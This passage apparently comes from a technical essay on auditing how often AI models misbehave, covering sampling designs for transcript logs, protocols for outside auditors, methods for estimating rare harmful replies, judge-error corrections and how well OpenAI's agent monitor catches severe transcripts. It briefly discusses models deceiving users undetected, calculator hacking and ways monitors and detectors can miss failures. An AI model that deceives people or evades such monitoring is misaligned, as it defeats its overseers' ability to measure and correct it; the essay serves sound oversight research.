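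The estimate is unbiased provided every case has some chance of selection. Whether it is also more precise depends on the data. The combination beats stratifying alone if risk weighting reduces the variance within groups on average, even if it increases it in some of them. It beats risk weighting alone if removing the differences between groups helps more than the proportional division hurts. The researchers tested this on six datasets where they knew all the correct labels, and measured how many times lower the squared error was than with simple random sampling:

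| Dataset | Cases the classifier got wrong | Labels | Strata only | Risk weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.7 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The proprietary dataset, with 342,035 cases and few errors, most resembles a transcript log. On it, 500 labels chosen with the combination gave the same accuracy as about 3,200 random ones. With 2,500 labels, the combination did slightly worse than risk weights alone, though the difference is within the noise. On a smaller set of digits, risk weights alone did clearly better, 3.4 to 2.2.

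The breast cancer result is the best argument for combining strata with risk weighting. The risk scores there were poor enough to make risk weighting alone worse than random sampling, but adding strata more than made up for it. An auditor won't know in advance whether a detector's scores are that poor, so adding strata is a worthwhile precaution. Methods that update the sampling as labels come in did even better on MNIST, reaching 10.3 with 100 labels, but they need several rounds of reading.

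### What breaks these designs

**Traffic that isn't in the log.** Weighting cannot correct for transcripts that had no chance of selection. Suppose the log is missing 5% of conversations because users deleted them or the company excluded them for privacy. Even if the auditors knew the rate in the remaining 95% was exactly 0.1%, the rate across all conversations could be anywhere from 0.095% to 5.1%. They can report that range or, as OpenAI did in its ChatGPT study, limit their claim to the traffic they could sample.

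Financial auditors often deal with missing records. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US board that oversees company auditors, explains that sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. An auditor who suspects missing sales should sample from another source that would include them, such as shipping documents. For an AI service, billing records or server request counts could show whether conversations are missing, even if not what was in them.

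A transcript may also disappear from the log after the auditors draw it but before they read it. Under the same standard, the auditor first checks whether the conclusion would still hold if all the missing items were bad. In the audit of 10,000 transcripts, each unflagged transcript represents 119, so 20 missing unflagged transcripts could add 0.24 percentage points to an estimate of about 0.1%. The auditors would have to find out why those transcripts disappeared.

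**Extreme weights.** Pinterest's floor keeps every probability above zero, but a tiny floor gives little protection. In the simulation ε was one in a million, so a post with a score of zero would be about 500,000 times less likely to be drawn than an equally popular post with a score of 0.5. A kind of misbehaviour that the detector doesn't recognise could score near zero. Most samples would miss it, and in the occasional sample that caught it, its extreme weight would make the estimate far too high.

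An auditor can limit how much risk weighting increases the variance by using half of the draws for a simple random sample and half for a risk-weighted one. Every transcript then has at least half the chance of selection it would have if all the draws were simple random ones. If the weights are based on the combined chance from both halves, no transcript can count for more than twice as much as it would in a simple random sample, and in the worst case the variance doubles.

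After Pinterest draws a sample, its system identifies days when a few heavily weighted posts dominate the estimate, and experts then check those posts by hand.

**Lost probabilities.** The weights have to match the probabilities with which transcripts were drawn. If the company updates its detector mid-month and keeps only the new scores, the auditors can't reconstruct earlier transcripts' chances of selection. Reviewers can also make the recorded probabilities wrong by skipping a long or dull transcript and taking the next one. For every run, Pinterest saves the sampled posts, their weights and the versions of the judge and policy. When it replaces the risk model, it computes the estimate with both the old and new scores to check that the two results agree.

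A single user with an automated script can generate thousands of similar conversations. If the auditors draw transcripts one at a time, this doesn't harm their estimate for that month, because the Horvitz–Thompson proof doesn't require transcripts to be independent. But the estimate becomes less precise if they draw users and read all of each user's transcripts. With 20 transcripts per user and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes from the same user, 10,000 transcripts would give about as precise an estimate as 3,400 independent ones.

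Heavy users also matter if the auditors want to predict next month's rate. De Waal and Scholtus distinguish the number of serious traffic accidents that happened last year from the number we should expect in a year. A complete count gives the first number but leaves the second uncertain. Likewise, if one script produced 300 of the 1,000 bad transcripts, the rate could fall by almost a third when its owner cancels the account. An interval for the future rate has to include that uncertainty, for example by treating each user's transcripts as a single unit when calculating the standard error.

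### Repairing an audit that has already happened

A company that has read only flagged transcripts can keep that work and add a random sample of unflagged ones. *AS 2315* describes the same method for auditing accounts. The auditor examines some items completely, samples the rest, projects the sample's errors to the group it came from, and adds the two error totals.

In the example, the flagged pool contributes 800 bad transcripts with no sampling error. If the auditors then read 5,000 random unflagged transcripts, the standard error of the overall rate is 20 per 100,000, about the same as for a simple random sample of 25,000 transcripts. This design requires a record of which transcripts the detector flagged at the time, and the judge has to apply the same definition of a bad transcript to both groups.

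If the auditors read only part of the flagged pool, their results are usable as long as they chose that part at random. If they chose the worst-looking cases, they also need a new random sample of the flagged transcripts. The same repair works for user complaints, with the conversations nobody complained about as the second group. It doesn't work for adversarial prompts. Those conversations were never part of real use, so the auditors have to sample the log from scratch.

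When nobody can go back to the log, perhaps because the company has deleted it, the remaining option is to model the selection. De Waal and Scholtus describe two approaches. Statisticians can estimate each unit's inclusion probability from recorded characteristics and weight by the inverse, as if they had designed the sample. Or they can use the sample to build a model that predicts the outcome, and apply it to the whole population. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two, so the estimate is still right if only one of the models is wrong.

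Like weighting by topic or length, all of these methods require that the recorded characteristics explain the selection and that every kind of transcript had some chance of being selected. A doubly robust method gives no protection if both models omit the same important characteristic.

Suppose a company bases its audit on complaints. Users notice half of the 1,000 bad transcripts in a month and complain about 10% of those. The other half are successful deceptions, which nobody complains about. With a perfect model of who complains, the company could scale the 50 complaints up to 500 bad transcripts, for an estimated rate of 0.05%. The successful deceptions had no chance of selection, so the estimate would miss them however many months of complaints the company collected.

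An auditor can't learn this from the complaints, since they would look the same if the log contained 50,000 undetected deceptions. De Waal and Scholtus are optimistic about research on samples like these, and note that statisticians can also combine them with a probability sample that measures the same outcome. But an AI company that still has its log would probably find it easier to draw a few hundred random transcripts than to defend a model of how users complain.

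### A protocol for an outside auditor

An outside auditor must get the transcripts from the company being audited, which has an interest in the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face incident was carried out by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

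Financial auditing already has rules for this situation. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor may select suspicious or unusual items to examine, but this "does not constitute audit sampling", and the auditor can't project the results to the whole population. Collecting more evidence of the same type also can't make up for its poor quality. These rules apply to company accounts, but an AI auditor could adopt them almost word for word, along with the following steps.

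Before seeing any results, the auditor and the company define the population in writing: the dates, products and users the audit covers, the unit it counts, and everything it leaves out. They also agree on the definition of the behaviour and the judge's instructions. Otherwise the company could exclude a product after learning that it performed badly.

**The auditor should check that the log is complete.** *AS 1105* requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information a company gives them, or to test the company's controls over it. The auditor can compare the number of transcripts in the log with billing records. They can also send conversations through the product from ordinary accounts and check whether these appear in the log.

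**The auditor should draw the sample independently.** The company first gives the auditor a list of transcript identifiers, with each transcript's risk score and a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. After receiving this list, the auditor generates random numbers to select the sample. Because the list is already fixed, the company can't remove a selected transcript without leaving a gap or edit one without changing its fingerprint. It also can't clean up the selected transcripts in advance, because it doesn't know which ones the auditor will choose. If privacy rules prevent the auditor from reading the transcripts, the company can run the agreed judge on its own servers, but the auditor should still select the sample.

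Fingerprints can't prove that the transcripts were genuine when the company made the list. Goyal and colleagues studied a related kind of cheating, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. In tests on 1,500 small classifiers, access to the model's internal layers was decisive for catching it. More queries and computing power helped more than internal access did in estimating the average difference in how classifiers treated two groups. If that pattern holds for large AI systems, an auditor who wants to estimate a failure rate should negotiate mainly for data, and ask for internal access if they suspect tampering.

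The auditor stores every transcript's inclusion probability, the detector version, and the random seed so that someone else can repeat the calculation. The auditor does not replace any drawn transcript. If one is missing or unreadable, the auditor reports how the estimate would change if it were bad.

**Discovery and measurement should use separate transcripts.** The auditor should also read flagged transcripts, complaints and the results of adversarial tests to look for new kinds of failure. After finding one, they should define it and then, without changing the definition, measure its rate in a random sample that was not used to find it.

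Using the same sample to define failures and estimate their rates overstates those rates, even if the sample is random. Suppose a model has many different rare failures, each occurring once in 10,000 transcripts, and the auditor reads 1,000. Each failure has about a 10% chance of appearing. Those that appear have a sample rate of at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate, and the auditor never defines the ones that don't. In a fresh sample, the failures the auditor defined would have an average rate of 1 in 10,000.

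## Estimating failures too rare for random sampling

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations of ChatGPT traffic would probably miss a failure this rare. Auditors can sometimes estimate its rate by making the failure more likely to appear, then adjusting the estimate to account for that increase. The adjustment requires probabilities that auditors don't record in an ordinary search for failures.

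### What 700,000 conversations can rule out

The lowest rate of new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues could rule out for GPT-5.4 was 0.0029%. This figure follows from their assumption that the audit finds every kind with at least ten examples among about 700,000 conversations. A kind that averages ten appearances per 700,000 conversations will appear fewer than ten times in nearly half of such samples, so the detectable rate has to be higher than 10 in 700,000. They accepted a 5% chance of missing anything and divided it among up to ten new kinds, leaving 0.5% for each. A kind has to average about 20 appearances before its chance of appearing fewer than ten times drops to 0.5%, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.0029%, or one in 35,000.

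By the same calculation, auditors would need about 200 million conversations to rule out new kinds of failure at a rate of one in 10 million, compared with 30 million for a known failure that they would recognise from one example.

The 0.0029% figure holds only if ten examples are always enough. The only evidence for this is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common. If the audit needed 100 examples, the lowest rate it could rule out would be about 0.018%, six times as high.

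### Rare prompts and rare replies

A failure rate of one in 10 million can arise in two ways. The prompt's share of real use, P(x), can be tiny, as when one conversation in 10 million contains a request on which the model always fails. Or the model's chance of failing on the prompt, f(x), can be tiny, as when every conversation contains an ordinary request on which the model fails one time in 10 million. Auditors can measure a tiny f(x) by studying one prompt in depth, but they can't study a rare prompt until they have found it.

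Models often have a small chance of failing on prompts they seem to handle safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

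The two kinds of rarity can also occur together. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. After another AI model reworded the question without trying to make it an attack, the chance was 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be useless for predicting what happens when another user asks the same question in different words.

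These are the main methods for each kind of rarity:

| Method | What it estimates | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over replies | Rare replies to a chosen prompt | Control of the model's internals, and its token probabilities |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Rare replies to a chosen prompt | The model's internal activations |
| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Rare replies to a chosen prompt | Token probabilities from before and after safety training |
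| Importance sampling over prompts | Rare prompts from a specified distribution | The probability of every prompt drawn |
| Extrapolation from the worst prompts | Rare prompts of the same kind as the test prompts | The chance of failure on each test prompt |

### Drawing replies from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling over replies uses an altered version of the model that fails more often. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes reply y, and q(y) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 otherwise. The auditors draw k replies from the altered model and calculate

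estimated failure probability = (1/k) × Σ h(y) × p(y)/q(y)

The estimate is right on average because q(y) cancels, as in inverse-probability weighting of logged transcripts. The weights are easy to compute here because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply.

Suppose the original model fails on a prompt 10 times per million, always with the same dangerous sentence, and the altered model writes that sentence 20% of the time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001/0.2 = 0.00005. If the auditors draw 1,000 replies from the altered model and 200 are failures, the estimate is 200 × 0.00005/1,000, or 10 per million. Its standard error is about 6% of the rate. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take 25 million replies.

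Real failures take more than one form. Suppose the original model gives the dangerous answer directly 2 times per million and hides it in a story 8 times per million. The altered model answers directly 20% of the time but writes the story only once in 10,000 replies. A direct answer now has a weight of 0.00001, while a story has a weight of 0.08, which is 8,000 times as large. These are the possible results of drawing 1,000 replies, if direct answers appear as often as expected:

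| Stories among the 1,000 replies | Chance | Estimate per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 2 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 82 |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 162 or more |

The estimates average 10 per million, as the theory predicts, but in nine audits out of ten the estimate will be a fifth of the true rate. The auditors will also be confident in it, because their 200 direct answers all have the same small weight and nothing in the sample suggests that a story is possible. If the altered model can never write the story, the estimate settles on 2 per million however many replies the auditors draw. This is selection bias again, because those failures can't enter the sample. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the altered distribution to cover everything the original model can write.

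Long replies make extreme weights more likely. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% per token, always in the same direction, the ratio for a 200-token reply is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

### Steering the model towards failure

Angell and colleagues alter the model by activation steering. They average the model's internal activations over safe examples and over unsafe ones, then add the difference between the averages to the activations while the model writes. Stronger steering produces more failures but moves the altered model further from the original, so they limit the importance weights in two ways. They can blend the original model's token probabilities into the steered model's, so that no reply becomes impossible. They can also steer only the first few tokens and let the original model finish. The remaining tokens then have the same probability under both models and cancel in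 the ratio.

They tried many combinations of these settings on 10% of the requests and used the best one for the rest. Estimates from 1,000 steered replies per request generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000 ordinary replies. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, where it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

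The evidence is weakest for the rarest failures. Counting failures directly in 10,000 replies is not enough to check an estimate far below one in 10,000, and some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the direct count was zero. A request with a true failure probability of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a failure in 10,000 replies and so entering the comparison. If it does, the direct count will overstate its rate at least tenfold. Disagreements at the low end may therefore come from errors in the direct count.

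The experiments covered single replies from models without a separate reasoning stage. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations, but they have not tested these extensions.

### Copying the promising replies

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of rare failures without altering the model. They start many replies at once, pause them at intervals, copy the ones that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. Each partial reply has a weight, and the weights always add up to one.

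Suppose 1,000 partial replies start with a weight of 0.001 each, and at the first pause ten of them, with a combined weight of 0.01, look more likely than the rest to end in failure. The program replaces those ten with 500 copies weighing 0.00002 each, and thins the other 990 to 500 replies weighing 0.00198 each. Half of the remaining computation now goes to a group that represents 1% of the probability. The estimated failure probability is the total weight of the replies that end in failure.

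The original model writes every token, and the estimate is right on average however the program groups the replies. Bad grouping makes it less precise, though. Liu and colleagues tested this on a toxic-story task with TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories. They ran each method repeatedly with 14,336 replies per run:

| Method | Average estimate per million | Spread between runs, per million |
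|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 12.4 (from a much larger sample) | 29 (calculated) |
| Steered model with reweighting | 16.7 | 37 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 21.4 | 70 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 18.6 | 48 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then by score | 12.9 | 20 |

The last version was the best of those highlighted and about as precise as direct sampling with twice as many replies. The gain is modest, and a single run could still be far off because the spread is larger than the rate itself. The reference rate of 12.4 per million is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 failures in a sample of 1,048,576. Given the spread, the averages are too close to show which method is more accurate.

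On this task the steered model did worse than direct sampling, whereas Angell and colleagues found that it needed at least 90% fewer samples. The results don't contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues ran the rival method themselves on a different model and behaviour. They show that an auditor can't assume the method will reduce the number of samples as much for a new behaviour.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 replies per run. For a request about illegal goods, the failure rate in a large direct sample was 0.25%. The weighted ensemble estimated 0.31% and the steered model 0.57%. At a rate of 0.25%, direct sampling would find two or three failures in 1,024 replies, so this result is little evidence of how well either method estimates failures that occur once in a million replies.

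Weighted ensembles have a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes. After sampling for very toxic stories, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the replies. The reference rate rose to 289 per million under this wider definition. The weighted ensemble estimated 285 and the steered model estimated 121. The steered model's estimate was low because Liu and colleagues had tuned it to produce very toxic stories, so it rarely wrote milder ones. Auditors who expect to revise their definitions should either use a method that samples from the original model or draw new replies after each revision.

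### Amplifying the failure and extrapolating back

When a developer trains a model to avoid a failure, comparing the model before and after the training shows how to bring the failure back. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this in three steps:

1. **Amplify.** They compute how safety training changed the probability of each next token. They then reverse the change and keep going in the same direction, past the original model, until failures are common.
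2. **Locate.** They choose how far to go by measuring how much the model's output distribution has changed. This requires many replies but no judge.
3. **Estimate.** They judge one batch of 1,024 replies at the chosen point. The batch gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of the failed replies show how quickly that rate is changing. They then extrapolate back to the safety-trained model, assuming that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line.

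*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, by Pernice and Aranguri, describes an earlier method that also extrapolates from a less safe variant. That method requires judging replies at several points along the way, while ALE needs only one batch.

In ALE's main example, the model Qwen3-8B has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. At the chosen point, 124 of 1,024 replies failed, or 12%. The safety-trained model was 5.5 steps away from that point, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on the extrapolated rate. If each step cut the failure rate fivefold, the result would be 17 per million, but if each step cut it sixfold, the result would be 6 per million.

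Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count, at failure rates as low as a few per 100,000. All the tests used short pieces of code from one model, and every target was common enough to produce at least five failures in a direct count.

The study also measured what happens when an altered model doesn't write the right failures. Reichherzer and colleagues used the same batches for importance sampling, and checked afterwards how many of the real failures consisted of a program that the amplified model had also written. Some of the results for longer code are below, where 1 would be a perfect estimate:

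| Rate by direct count | Real failures that the amplified batch covered | Extrapolation ÷ direct count | Reweighting ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, reweighting gave a rate 77 times too low, and the upper end of its 95% interval was still 50 times too low because the interval could not account for failures missing from the batch. In the second row, a single failure with a huge weight made the estimate 11 times too high. Reweighting was better when coverage was nearly complete, but an auditor can't measure coverage without the direct count that the method is meant to replace. It is sensible to compute both estimates and distrust them if they disagree, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both were far too low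 in the third row.

### Searching for rare prompts

Research on estimating rare failures in language models largely started with prompts. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a random input would make a tiny model choose a particular next word or word fragment. They established the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

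Importance sampling worked best. It searched for inputs that made the target more likely and weighted each by its probability under the original distribution. The researchers adapted one version from a jailbreak search, and they note that any adversarial search can become an estimator if someone can compute the sampling ratios.

An ordinary adversarial search doesn't keep those ratios. The tester saves the prompts that worked and discards the rest, along with any record of how likely the search was to try each one. Even with that record, calculating the weight also requires the probability that a real user would send the prompt. Wu and Hilton knew that probability because they had defined the input distribution themselves. Nobody knows it for a real chatbot, so importance sampling is much easier to apply to replies, whose probabilities the tester can compute from the model.

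In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use an artificial prompt distribution, generated by turning random numbers into strings of tokens. They progressively concentrate on strings that produce more extreme behaviour, such as very long replies. If 10% of strings pass the first of five increasingly high thresholds, and 10% of those that pass each threshold also pass the next, the probability of passing all five is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and they applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They warn that the results are for comparing models under a common distribution and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

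Search can also fail to find anything. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often found no example of the rarest targets and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a real auditor wouldn't know those probabilities.

Some researchers therefore want to estimate the probability of a failure without finding one. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search for every catastrophic behaviour. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into an apparently random number. Finding an input that produces a chosen number is practically impossible, but anyone can calculate the probability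 that a random input produces it by treating the output as random.

Wu and Hilton fitted a distribution to a language model's internal activations and extrapolated into its tail. This method outperformed direct sampling but not importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate rare events because it treats two parts of each activation as independent. Their alternative drops that assumption but still needs a fitted model of typical activations, so an error in that model will bias the estimate.

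### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test prompt produces a bad reply, even if the model never gave one. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a much larger set is to produce a bad reply.

The negative logarithm of the worst prompt's failure probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The negative logarithm has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.7 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a failure probability of about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably have found no failures.

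Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts asking for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a dangerous reply among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific dangerous sentence, which takes little compute but misses replies that give the same information in other words. Angell and colleagues suggest that importance sampling over replies could estimate the probability of any harmful answer.

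The forecast requires the test prompts and the later prompts to come from the same distribution. Even then, the ten worst test prompts may not represent the tail. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that the method usually overestimates the failure rate but can underestimate it if the test set misses a rare group of prompts on which the model fails often. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing it, in which case the ten worst prompts would give no evidence of it. On average, two of the next 100,000 prompts would contain the phrase.

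Benchmarks have the same problem when models get nearly everything right. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) points out that near-perfect scores can hide large differences in reliability. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time. Demonstrating 99.999% reliability by random testing would take about 300,000 correct answers in a row.

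### When old prompts cannot trigger the failure

All of these methods need prompts that could cause the failure. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample risky conversations and then correct for the oversampling, but warn that even this would not be enough if a new capability creates failures that old conversations don't trigger.

Suppose a company lets its assistant send emails for the first time, and 2% of later conversations use this feature. No user asked for an email in earlier conversations, so replaying them can't show how often the assistant emails the wrong person. This error could occur in anywhere from 0 to 2% of later conversations. Reweighting the old conversations can't narrow this range, because conversations that use the feature had no chance of being selected.

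Wu and Hilton propose testing on an artificial distribution wide enough to give every possible future input some probability. If each real prompt is at least c times as likely in that distribution as in real use, the failure rate in real use is at most the failure rate on the artificial distribution divided by c. But c would probably be tiny. If it were one in a million, showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million conversations would require showing that its rate on the artificial distribution is below 10⁻¹³. The rarest events in their experiments had a probability of 10⁻⁹, and those were single tokens output by models with at most four layers.

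The company can write test prompts for the email feature, which may show how it can fail but can't measure how often it will. The company needs data from real use to estimate that rate, and Jones and colleagues suggest small beta tests and forecasts that developers update during deployment. If 30,000 randomly chosen beta conversations that use the feature contain no misdirected email, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.01% for conversations like those. People who join a beta test may use email differently from other users, so the company would have to sample again after the full release.

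## Errors by the judge and detectors tested on their own catches

A random sample gives the wrong rate if the judge makes mistakes, and a larger one gives the same wrong rate more precisely. Let p be the true rate. The judge's recall, r, is the share of bad transcripts that it marks as bad, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of good transcripts that it marks as bad. As the sample grows, the measured rate settles on

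measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose the hypothetical company has an AI model judge all of the million transcripts in its log, 1,000 of which are bad. The model has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so it marks 900 of the bad transcripts and 999 of the good ones as bad. The measured rate is therefore 0.19%, almost twice the true rate of 0.1%. The difference is not sampling error, because the model has judged the whole log.

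Dobi and colleagues use this case to explain why Pinterest worries more about false alarms than misses when violations are rare. A judge that misses a tenth of violations can't lower the measured rate by more than a tenth, but there is no such limit on how far false alarms can raise it. The same judge would give these results at other true rates:

| True rate | Measured rate | Measured ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
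| 0.01% | 0.109% | 10.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.190% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.999% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 9.09% | 0.9 |

The two kinds of mistake cancel when the true rate of misbehaviour is about 1%. They also distort trends. If the company halved misbehaviour from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured rate would fall by only 24%, from 0.190% to 0.145%, because the false alarms would remain.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

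Auditors who know r and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, the correction gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.1%.

When the behaviour is rare, the auditors have to know f very accurately. If people check 1,000 good transcripts and find one false alarm, the 95% interval for f runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. At the upper end, the corrected rate would be negative. Even with 10,000 checks, the corrected rate would have a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points, a third of that rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore plan their validation budgets around the number of good posts people need to check. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the correction once the false alarm rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured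 rate.

Having people reread everything the judge marked is often less work. The company's reviewers would read 1,899 transcripts and discard 999, leaving 900, or 0.09% of the log. The remaining error comes from the 100 bad transcripts that the judge passed, which are much harder to find because they are scattered among the 998,101 unmarked ones.

Auditors should also measure r and f on transcripts like the ones they are auditing, as Pinterest does, since a test set collected for convenience might contain easier cases. Human reviewers make mistakes too. On one policy, judged against policy experts' labels, a majority vote of three reviewers caught 3.3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer than the single reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more. Replacing one AI judge with the other could therefore change the measured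 rate even if the content stayed the same.

The final interval should include the uncertainty in r and f, which can be large. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) audited 17 language models for authoritarian attitudes and used the same correction, under the name "adjusted count". When the models answered survey questions in their own words, AI judges interpreted the answers. The corrected rate for one model, EuroLLM 9B, was 52%, with a 95% interval from 33% to 100%. When models chose from fixed options, which needed no judge, the intervals typically extended only a few percentage points to either side.

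### Verification bias

To measure a detector's recall, auditors need a set of known failures. If most of those are known because the detector caught them, its measured recall will be too high. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors are more likely to verify a diagnosis after a positive test.

Begg and Greenes (1983), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*, examined data on 650 patients who had a liver scan. Doctors had established whether the disease was present in only 344 of them:

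| | Disease confirmed | Disease ruled out | Never verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 231 | 32 | 166 | 429 |
| Normal scan | 27 | 54 | 140 | 221 |

Among the verified patients, the scan detected 231 of 258 cases, a recall of 90%. But doctors had verified 61% of patients with abnormal scans and only 37% of those with normal ones. If unverified patients had the disease at the same rate as verified patients with the same scan result, about 377 people with abnormal scans and 74 with normal scans had it, and the scan's recall was 84%.

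The bias can be much worse for an AI detector, because hardly anyone reads unflagged transcripts. The company's detector flags 800 of the 1,000 bad transcripts. Suppose reviewers confirm all 800, and staff happen to come across 10 of the 200 it missed. The company then knows of 810 failures, so the detector's measured recall is 800/810, or 98.8%, when its true recall is 80%. If a detector caught only 200 of the 1,000 and staff also came across 5% of its 800 misses, its measured recall would be 200/240, or 83%, when its true recall is 20%.

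Collecting known failures for another year would not fix the inflated recall, because the catches and the chance discoveries would grow in proportion. Any correction that uses this recall would also be wrong. Dividing the 800 confirmed failures by 98.8% gives an estimate of 810 bad transcripts, when there are really 1,000.

### Retraining on reviewed flags

A company might retrain its detector on the transcripts that reviewers have labelled, which in the example are 800 bad transcripts and 9,990 false alarms. The detector can learn to tell the two apart, which would reduce false alarms, but the training data doesn't include the 200 bad transcripts it missed. The retrained detector might catch a few of those that resemble the known failures, but it can't learn from this data to recognise a different kind of failure.

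Retraining could make the misses harder to catch. If engineers add unflagged transcripts as examples of good behaviour, the 200 bad ones among them will carry the wrong label, and the detector will learn to treat them as good.

A test on reviewed flags would show fewer false alarms and high recall, so it would not reveal the problem. The new detector would then select the next month's training data.

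Randomly sampling unflagged transcripts would break this cycle, but slowly. Only 0.02% of the company's unflagged transcripts are bad, so a sample of 5,000 would contain one failure on average. A sample that size can put an upper limit on how many failures the detector could be missing, but one failure is not enough to train it. The IRS can update its scoring formula from random audits because errors in tax returns are common. For rare failures, engineers would have to find training examples in other ways, such as user complaints, adversarial tests or a detector that works differently, and keep the random sample for measuring recall.

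### How good is OpenAI's monitor?

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI tested the monitor for its internal coding agents by running it ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3 out of 4. The monitor scored them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time, which would be 205 of the 210 runs.

What this figure shows depends on how the 21 transcripts were found, which OpenAI's description of the test does not explain. If they came from OpenAI's usual human review, which mainly covers transcripts scored 3 or 4, the monitor or an earlier version of it had already caught them, and the test mostly shows that the monitor scores consistently. If staff reported them independently or found them in a random sample, the result is much better evidence of recall.

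Suppose, as a made-up example, that OpenAI were 40 times as likely to learn of a severe transcript if the monitor had flagged it. A monitor that missed half of all severe transcripts would then have a measured recall of 97.6%.

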